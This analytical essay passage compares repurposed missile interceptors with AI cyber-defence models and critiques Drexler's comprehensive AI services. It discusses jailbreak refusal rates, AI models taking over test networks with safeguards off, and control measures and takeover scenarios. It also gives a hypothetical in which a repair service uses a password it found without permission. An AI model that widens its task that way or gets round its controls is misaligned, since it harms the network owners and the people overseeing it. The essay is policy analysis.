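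Even a correct classification may not reveal what a government intends. *When Does Competition Become Conflict* (Blagden, 2021) describes a dispute in international relations over whether a state's intentions can be inferred from the forces it builds. Defensive realists think this may be possible, while offensive realists consider it hopeless because aggressors have reasons to hide their plans. The RM-48U, which started as a practice target, is a useful example for the offensive realists.

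### Distinguishability and integration

Some weapons are easier to limit by treaty than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains part of the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The paper assesses it from the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

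A treaty needs more inspections when distinguishability is low. If integration is also high, those inspections are riskier for the host, because inspectors will see much more than the weapon they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of legitimate trade secrets. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too.

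They expect better results when a technology is either hard to distinguish or widely used, but not both. States may accept intrusive inspections of a technology that is hard to distinguish but has few uses. If a technology is widely used but easy to recognise, states can monitor it from a distance or restrict what inspectors see.

Vaynman and Volpe rate air defence as easy to distinguish from civilian technology and highly integrated. An air-traffic radar has no missile launchers beside it, and scientific sounding rockets are much simpler than interceptors. They note that some parts can still move from military to civilian use. When the US military began retiring the Nike Ajax interceptor in the 1960s, NASA used the leftover booster motors in cheap sounding rockets.

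Because this rating covers air defence as a whole, it doesn't distinguish the SM-6 from the Tamir. Jervis's distinction between attack and defence is more useful for comparing them. The next table combines it with Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration. The ratings are rough judgements, and the last column applies their predictions to a hypothetical treaty that would allow the original use and ban the new one.

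| Case | Could an outsider tell the new use from the original one? | Integration | Prospects for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-6 on a destroyer | Hardly | High, because it shares launch cells and networks with other weapons | Poor |
| SM-6 in a Typhon battery | Fairly easily | Lower, because the battery has few tasks | Good |
| S-300 or S-400 fired at cities | Not before launch | High, because Russia's air defence depends on these systems | Poor |
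| RM-48U | Perhaps up close, but not on radar | High, because it shares launchers and factories with the S-400 | Poor without inspections |
| Retired S-200 | Hardly | Low | Possible with inspections |
| Patriot ambush | Only by the battery's position | High | Poor |
| SM-3 used against satellites | Hardly | High on a ship, lower at a land base | Possible with inspections on land |

The American offer in 2022 to let Russia inspect the Aegis Ashore sites fits this pattern. Those sites have a narrow task, whereas inspecting a destroyer's launch cells could reveal how the ship was armed for every kind of battle.

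Retired interceptors are among the cheapest to repurpose, but they may also be the easiest to control, because showing them to inspectors would reveal little about a country's current defences. The UN's inspections of Iraq's S-75 engines are only weak evidence that they are easy to control, since Iraq had lost a war and could not freely refuse. An undefeated government would need a reason to agree, and Russia has little incentive to give up a supply of cheap missiles while it is using them.

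## AI models for cyber defence

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail for AI. For now, the companies that build the strongest AI models mostly decide for themselves who may use them to look for software flaws. The United States had to alter its HIMARS launchers before handing them to Ukraine, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the model and can read each request, refuse it or close the account.

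### Where repair and attack part

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its developers did not intend. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but copy the name in without checking its length. A longer name would then overwrite the memory next to it. People look for such flaws by reading the code or by feeding the program strange inputs until something goes wrong. They then build an input that reliably triggers the fault, which proves that the flaw is real.

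Up to this point, defender and attacker do the same work. A defender then adds a check on the length of the name, tests that the program still works and sends the new version to users. An attacker chooses the extra bytes so that the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, and sends those bytes to a machine that still has the old version. This usually gives the attacker control of one machine, and reaching the rest of the network takes many more steps.

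Defensive and offensive uses of an AI model are hard to tell apart until the work ends in a patch or an intrusion, much as an S-300 launch looks the same at first whether the crew is firing at an aircraft or a city. Even those outcomes can serve either purpose. Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find out whether a criminal could. A patch can also help an attacker, who can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

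### A contest that ended in repairs

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams designed systems to secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The systems had to work without human help during the contest. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security firm that took part, explains that teams earned points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy.

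Seven of the 90 teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, compared with one in the semifinal a year earlier.

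CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in programs written in Java but none of the six in C. If the language made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 2,500 tries. Other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap. The result is still worrying because C is common in operating systems and network equipment, where an unrepaired flaw can do a lot of damage.

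The teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models, or about $152 for each successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a reported flaw or a bundle of these, so a complete repair often cost more than $152, but it was still cheap compared with days of an engineer's time. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

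DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that the teams had released their systems as open source. An attacker can download one, remove the part that writes patches and keep the part that finds flaws. The result is far from a complete attack tool, because the system's proof of a flaw only has to trigger it, and the attacker would still have to turn that into an intrusion. But the contest's scoring rules, which shaped what the teams built, don't bind anyone who uses the systems afterwards.

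### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so unlike the systems in DARPA's contest, it is not built to finish by producing a patch. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing and said the purpose was to give defenders "a head start". Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

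The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It provided $100 million in usage credits for the preview, according to a blog post by the software vendor Gaugr. After that, approved security researchers would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Gaugr also lists $4 million in donations to open-source groups, whose volunteers maintain a lot of critical code with little money.

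In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was extending access to about 150 more organisations, if they met its entry conditions. That would make roughly 200, a tiny fraction of those that depend on the software. A hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use the model, Mythos Preview, to check a program its own staff wrote. Unauthorised users reportedly got access to the model, according to a news summary on the aggregator FeedBagel.

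OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to individual security professionals as well as companies. The original terms barred members from using the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Participants have included US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testers in the United States and Britain.

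OpenAI now offers vetted users its most capable models for dual-use security work under the name Daybreak. According to *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must supply extra identification and describe their professional use. Identity matters because a request to prove that a flaw is real looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or a thief. Attackers have obtained help from AI models by presenting their work as security testing. With identity checks, they also need a credible identity or a stolen account. OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

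Refusals are the main barrier for everyone else. OpenAI tests its models with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. OpenAI says its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A persistent attacker can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Repeated attempts also form a pattern that OpenAI can notice. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and now uses more context when monitoring high-risk users, which makes it harder to hide an attack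 by splitting it across innocent-looking conversations.

Stricter refusals also block some legitimate work. A developer may need a working demonstration of a flaw before spending a week fixing it, and a tester hired to break into a network needs help with the intrusion. Vetted access restores that help for approved users, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal their accounts.

### What the same models can do in attack

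The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can use these abilities to attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that runs from exploring a network to taking it over. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

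The institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in, so a model has to find its own. Two OpenAI models have solved it, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Full takeovers |
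|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would do that only about once in 20 tries, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

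The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In a real company, five hours of intrusion might set off an alarm, and staff could disconnect the affected machines. The result is also weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do, because the public versions refuse most such requests. It is a better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, or what anyone could do with an equally skilled future model whose developer imposed no limits.

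*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A company with vetted access to the model could run a similar attack on its own network, with permission, and close the routes that the model found. At $50 a run, it could do this after every major change.

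### Weaknesses in cryptography

The same problem is much harder to fix in cryptography. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A faster way to solve one weakens every system that relies on it, however carefully programmers wrote the code. Everyone then has to move to a method based on a different mathematical problem, because patching a single program isn't enough.

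*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks foreign codes, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the agency did not specify which existing systems were affected. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

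Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

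The joint statement does not mention a pause in research, but two people quoted anonymously in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had largely stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as research, since the joint statement includes a defence of testing models for cryptographic skill before release.

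Reuters reported that the NSA is considering more lasting rules, which might require researchers to have security clearances and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions because of its strong interest in encryption. But an agency that breaks codes could use an unpublished weakness against foreign targets, which would give it a reason to delay warning defenders.

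Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She thinks researchers should disclose dangerous weaknesses carefully, so that defenders have time to respond, but should keep looking for them. She argues that people can trust cryptography only if experts keep trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

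Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. Their decision to withhold their methods is compatible with her argument, but a long pause would not be.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new cryptography takes *y* years, and an attacker needs *z* years to break the old cryptography. Some of the data is at risk whenever *x* + *y* > *z*. The sum includes *x* because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a company's records must stay secret for five years and its move takes three, the old cryptography has to hold for eight years.

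Supporters of a pause hope to make *z* longer. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American work, in which case a pause would delay the attacker. If Chinese researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses on their own, a pause hardly changes *z*. It could even make *y* longer, because fewer organisations hurry to replace cryptography that nobody has shown to be weak. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their own moves after the announcement of the December findings, which is consistent with that worry.

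Theft and independent discovery call for different precautions. Tighter security around the findings protects against theft without stopping the search for weaknesses, and both companies say they have tightened it. A pause makes most sense for work that is close to a usable attack, because a thief would gain a lot from it and defenders have already been warned. The case for pausing all research is much weaker. Ideas are at least as hard to contain as programs, and Reuters noted that the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs in the 1990s.

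### A lasting advantage or a delay

Anthropic's phrase "a head start" implies that others will catch up, and they quickly have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the AI Security Institute's full attack simulations, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Less than eight months after Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened one in every attempt. A company that restricts its own model therefore can't expect to limit such abilities to chosen customers for long.

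The argument that defenders would gain a lasting advantage depends on flaws being repaired. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, that flaw is useless to later attackers, whatever model they have. Developers can also check new code before they release it, when outsiders usually cannot. If defenders used the head start to remove most of the flaws a model could find, an attacker who later got an equally good model would find few left.

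The results of DARPA's contest give a rough idea of how many flaws an attacker could still find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a defender's system finds 77 and patches 61. If an attacker's system is equally good and tends to find the same flaws, it would find the 16 that the defender found but did not patch. If it finds flaws independently of the defender's system, it would find 77 per cent of the 39 unpatched flaws, or about 30. If human developers also repair the 16, the attacker would find none in the first case and about 18 in the second.

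An attacker may need only one flaw. Each new model will also find flaws that older ones missed, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new model, preferably before attackers get it. Anthropic's partners reported finding 10,000 flaws, but software becomes safer only as fast as developers can write, test and distribute the repairs, and a small open-source project may have one volunteer to do all of this.

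How long the advantage lasts therefore depends on the software. A web browser can update itself on most machines within days, so even a short head start may be enough to fix the flaws found in it permanently. A factory controller or a cheap router may run for ten years without an update. For these devices, restricted access only delays attackers from finding a flaw, and a patch that the owner never installs may help them find it sooner by showing where to look.

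## Drexler's defensive services, tested against the record

Limiting access to cyber models gives defenders a head start of a few months. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) offers hope of more durable protection from AI-run defences too strong for any hostile actor to overcome. He developed it mainly in answer to the fear that a superintelligent machine would seize power for its own purposes. He left mostly open what people will do with a defensive system once they own it. The history of interceptors is much better evidence on that question than on the fear of a machine seizing power, where it is weak because interceptors have no purposes of their own.

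### Services instead of one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the way companies build AI, whereas much of the early writing on AI risk imagined a single machine that improves itself, acquires general abilities and then pursues its own goals. Developers divide the work into tasks, such as designing, training and testing a system, and automate them piece by piece. AI research consists of such tasks too, so automating them can accelerate progress without any machine rewriting itself. The products are services, including the service of building new services. Together they could eventually do everything a general agent could.

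Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system might contain more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has, because that knowledge helps it translate textbooks, but it takes in a text, returns a translation, and stops. The job doesn't require acquiring money or resisting a shutdown. Drexler expects commercial pressure to reinforce this, since a system that uses computing power on anything except its task is a worse product.

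Developers can limit a service by specifying its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Driving software, for instance, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Developers can also control what enters and leaves the system, even if nobody understands what happens inside. A system can't use information it has never received or pass it to another system.

Monitors can also watch which other services a system calls on. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. Its requests for help with cooking and delivery would be unremarkable, but a request for help making neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

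He sees no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it. His security argument is about how the rest of the world could live with them:

1. Very powerful AI capabilities can arrive as services before anyone builds a superintelligent general agent.
2. People can apply those capabilities to defence.
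3. They can prepare without opposition from such agents, which do not exist yet.
4. Once the defences are strong enough, they can constrain a hostile agent that appears later.

In the third step, preparation would begin with AI systems that design attacks competing against AI systems that design defences. The simulations' rules on which attacks were allowed would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have far more resources. Governments or others would then deploy the winning defences, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and intervene where necessary. A superintelligent newcomer would be one of many capable actors, most of them better equipped.

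Preparation meets no opposition in this argument only because the hostile machines don't exist yet. Other governments already object to defensive preparations, as Russia did to the American interceptors in Romania.

The second step has a similar gap. Drexler names "the offensive potential of nominally defensive systems" as a leading strategic problem, but then sets aside questions about human preferences and actions to describe "impartial, genuinely defensive security services". In the missile cases, human preferences and actions almost entirely determined whether interceptors were used for defense or attack.

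### Defensive stability between states

Drexler's later essays deal more directly with governments. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) proposed that rival powers continue their present policies but prepare to "pivot" to defence late in an AI arms race, when AI might let them design and build defensive systems very quickly and on a huge scale. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) set out the choice as a table of stylised payoffs.

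| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks superiority |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks defensive stability | +95 for each | −100 for A, +100 for B |
| A seeks superiority | +100 for A, −100 for B | Anything from −100 to +100 for each |

If victory in a race is worth 100 and defeat −100, a race won with probability *p* has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds 95 only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argues that no government can be anywhere near that confident of winning, because it can't reliably predict AI research, learn what its rivals know or foresee how new weapons would perform in a war.

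With the same numbers, a state also has a reason to cheat, because it gets 100 instead of 95 if it secretly seeks superiority while its rival cooperates. Suppose inspectors catch the cheat in time with probability *q*, after which both sides return to a race worth zero on average. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *q*), which is less than 95 if *q* exceeds 5 per cent.

Inspectors could meet that standard fairly easily, but it is low only because Drexler assumes that AI will make both sides so rich that victory adds little. If cooperation were worth 60, inspectors would need a 40 per cent chance of catching the cheat. He admits that his figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or regaining "sacred national soil". Russia's war in Ukraine suggests that some governments value these things far more than his figures assume.

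To make cheating visible, Drexler proposes "precisely constrained weapon systems" and what he calls structured transparency, meaning agreed checks that reveal certain facts and conceal the rest. He cites Jervis and argues that AI could make defensive forces much easier to tell from offensive ones. But he expects the necessary capabilities to arrive in sequence, starting with provably secure software, followed by structured transparency, huge manufacturing capacity, the ability to design and deploy new systems at scale, and finally the mass deployment of verifiably defensive systems. States might therefore have much better factories for some time before they have verified defences.

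Drexler thinks a late pivot is feasible partly because so much technology carries over from offence to defence. Engineers could switch to defensive work, and factories could convert instead of closing. The RM-48U shows that technology also carries over from defence to offence.

### The objection from repurposing

The missile cases suggest the following argument against relying on bounded services for defence:

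1. No interceptor chose its new role. Its owner, or the crew that controlled it, did.
2. The interceptor's lack of goals and judgement therefore did nothing to prevent the change.
3. An AI service may also lack goals of its own, and its developer may strictly limit what it decides.
4. Limits on what a service decides do not limit what its owner decides to do with it.
5. A service without agency can therefore still become a means of attack, and something other than its lack of agency has to prevent that.

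Owners did not turn every interceptor to attack, and they may not turn every defensive service to attack either. The argument is also consistent with Drexler's case that services are less likely than general agents to pursue plans of their own.

Drexler would probably accept all five statements. In the preface to his 2019 report, he says that the services model makes the behaviour of AI systems more tractable and draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them. He also calls AI services neutral in their potential applications and warns that they could empower bad actors, although other services could help detect and stop those people. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still lists human misuse among the real risks.

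The disagreement is about how far the advantages of services extend. One advantage, according to Drexler, is that developers can reuse tested components in systems adapted to new purposes. Raytheon built the SM-6 in much this way from parts of other missiles, and Russia did the same with the RM-48U. A service that reliably follows instructions is safer than one with its own plans, but it is also more useful to an attacker who gains control of it.

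### When a service widens its own task

Suppose a hospital hires a service to find and repair flaws in its billing program. An employee then gives the service the address of another hospital's server and asks it to find a way in. The service is repurposed by doing what the employee asked.

Now suppose the employee asks only for the repair. The service needs a password to finish its tests, finds one on a different machine and uses it without permission. No person chose the new target. The service widened its own task, perhaps because its training rewarded finished repairs and did not penalise intrusions.

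The closest missile comparison to the second case is an accident in 2001, when an S-200 crew unintentionally shot down a Russian airliner. The missile did not plan its route, whereas an AI system might find an unauthorised route by reasoning about how to complete its job. Drexler takes this possibility seriously even for groups of bounded services, which he says could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour through their interactions.

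Better training and testing can make a service less likely to use the stray password, but they do nothing about an employee with bad intentions. Identity checks can stop some of those employees, but the service could still misbehave when an honest employee is using it. Cutting the service off from every machine except the one it is repairing helps in both cases, so Drexler's controls at the boundary are more useful than arguing that the service lacks agency.

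### How far software resembles a missile

The comparison with missiles changes a good deal depending on who runs the software.

| | Interceptor | Service on a supplier's servers | Model that users can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a new use in advance? | Usually only the owner | The supplier, if it checks requests | Only the person running it |
| Who can stop it? | The owner | The supplier | Only the person running it |
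| Cost of another unit | About $50,000 to more than $10 million | Computing time | Computing time |
| Limits on new tasks | Seeker, fuze, warhead and range | Filters, account rules and the model's abilities | The model's abilities |

The supplier of a hosted service can log and refuse individual requests, whereas Ukraine's partners could object to a Patriot shot only afterwards.

That safeguard works only if the supplier and the user are different organisations and the supplier wants to prevent the attack. Russian commanders controlled their own S-300s, so no outside supplier could stop them from firing the missiles at ground targets. A government that ran an AI service in its own data centre would also have no outside supplier to stop it, and the service's logs would mostly record the government's own orders.

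Software that users can copy is harder to control than a missile. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler observes that developers can train and run a given AI architecture any number of times for many purposes. AI models therefore lack the scarcity that made the United States and Ukraine sparing with SM-6s and Patriots. One copy of a model can attack a network while another protects the attacker's own, and the two copies compete only for computing time.

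AI systems also have weaker physical limits. Drexler argues that they still have natural gaps, because a system will reliably lack abilities far from its task. A translation system, for example, won't be able to steer a vehicle. This is persuasive for a system trained on one task, but the strongest cyber models are general-purpose.

How close the harmful task is to the permitted one also matters. Translation has little in common with most kinds of attack, but a program that finds software flaws to repair them already does much of an intruder's work. Defensive services will often have an offensive use as close to their intended one as hitting satellites was to intercepting missiles for the SM-3.

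### Drexler's likely replies

Drexler could reply that defenders of computer networks can remove the flaws that attackers exploit. He points to seL4, an operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved important properties of its code. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, a stolen flaw-finding tool would find far fewer flaws. Missile defence has no equivalent, because Ukraine cannot build anything that makes a crowded street immune to fragments.

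He calls such software "unhackable", which is too strong. A proof covers only the properties someone has specified and assumes the hardware behaves as described. It does not stop a thief with a stolen password, and many old routers will never receive the new code. Even so, proofs could preserve defenders' advantage much longer than restricted access does.

Drexler's answer for physical defence relies on scale. In the 2024 essay he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy roughly similar quantities. Suppose two neighbours each have 1,000 defensive systems, and it takes two of them to stop one attacking system. If one neighbour secretly converts 100 to attack, the other needs only 200 to stop them. The attack would overwhelm the defence only if more than 500 were converted, so inspectors could miss small violations without disaster.

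This is a good argument for building large defences if the defender can put them in the right places. Ukraine had the opposite ratio in 2026, when Russia could make RM-48Us faster than Patriot missiles arrived. An attacker can also concentrate on one city while the defender has to cover many. With software, the defender's margin could disappear overnight, because an attacker with enough computers can run thousands of new copies without converting any launchers.

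Drexler would also reply that states could verify capabilities instead of trusting each other. The arms control record on this is mixed, since verification worked fairly well for missile tests but not for the launchers in Romania. Drexler's 2019 plan avoids part of the difficulty because it calls for monitoring physical capabilities and estimating the most harm an untrusted actor could do with them. Inspectors can count launchers and large data centres more easily than they can tell what a program is for.

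Drexler also expects people to give machines control of fast tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves, with time to choose among the options that AI systems suggest. That would reduce the danger of a machine taking over, but it helps less with the repurposing of interceptors, because people chose to use them against ships and cities.

### Uneven development

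Critics of the services model have argued that it depends too much on rival powers staying roughly equal. If one country secretly developed much better AI chips, a rival that stole its software might still lack the hardware to run it. The leader could then use its services for attack with little fear of retaliation. Even equal powers might not deter each other if whoever struck first was almost certain to win.

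*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also warns that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Such an imbalance would make repurposing more dangerous, because the leading power could turn its defensive services against rivals too weak to stop it.

Drexler concedes much of this. He says in his 2019 report that rapid progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competitors, and that strong advantages in a few critical tasks could be decisive. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he adds that a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy the electronics in its rival's data centres.

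Drexler answers that nobody can know in advance who will lead, so both sides have reason to agree beforehand. If that uncertainty ends before the verified defences are ready, it is a weaker basis for an agreement, because a government sure of its lead would have less reason to sign and its rival would have more reason to panic.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a well-known AI takeover scenario for giving the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. His point favours Drexler, because if many countries and companies have good defensive services, a leader must be much further ahead to overpower them.

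But better technology doesn't always reach the people under attack. Ukraine, for example, ran short of Patriot interceptors, which other countries made. A defensive AI service would have the same weakness if one supplier could withdraw it, because a supplier that can cut off a customer to stop it from attacking can also leave it undefended.

### Narrow outputs, controlled targets and outside checks

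The SM-3 was hard to turn against ships because its kill vehicle could do little besides intercept. A developer can make an AI service somewhat narrow in the same way by limiting what it returns. For example, a software repair service could send a tested patch directly to the program's maintainers without giving the customer a working demonstration of the flaw. This would inconvenience honest users who need the demonstration.

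Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if customers can ask enough questions. Suppose a service only reports whether the code it receives contains a serious flaw. An attacker could submit half of a million-line program, then half of whichever part contained the flaw, and repeat until one line remained. Twenty answers would be enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real programs don't divide so neatly, so the search would take longer, but a service with narrow outputs still needs to limit the number and pattern of requests. Drexler's *Framework* includes rate control and query filtering among the tools for structured transparency.

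Controlling a service's targets and data is a more direct way to limit repurposing, and the HIMARS lock worked on a similar principle. A network-testing service could refuse to connect to any machine until its owner had approved the test, ideally through a separate organisation. For especially dangerous tasks, the service could require permission from several parties, another tool Drexler lists. Withholding data is less effective with open-source software, because an attacker can download the victim's code and present it as their own.

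These controls have to keep working after the model is stolen. A filter on the supplier's server is useless once a thief runs the model elsewhere. A small model that never learned to carry out an intrusion is still limited after someone copies it, although a thief might retrain it or combine it with other tools. This is a reason to use specialised systems for defence wherever they work well enough, even if a general model would be somewhat better.

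Outside verification matters most when the owner might change the service's purpose. Iraq broke its missile limits while inspectors were away, and a supplier or government could as easily change a filter after an audit. Auditors would need continuing access to records that the operator could not secretly edit, including which targets the service contacted and who approved them. They could compare those records with the data centre's total computing use to look for unlogged work. Structured transparency might let them do this without reading every customer's code, which would make the checks easier for companies and governments to accept.
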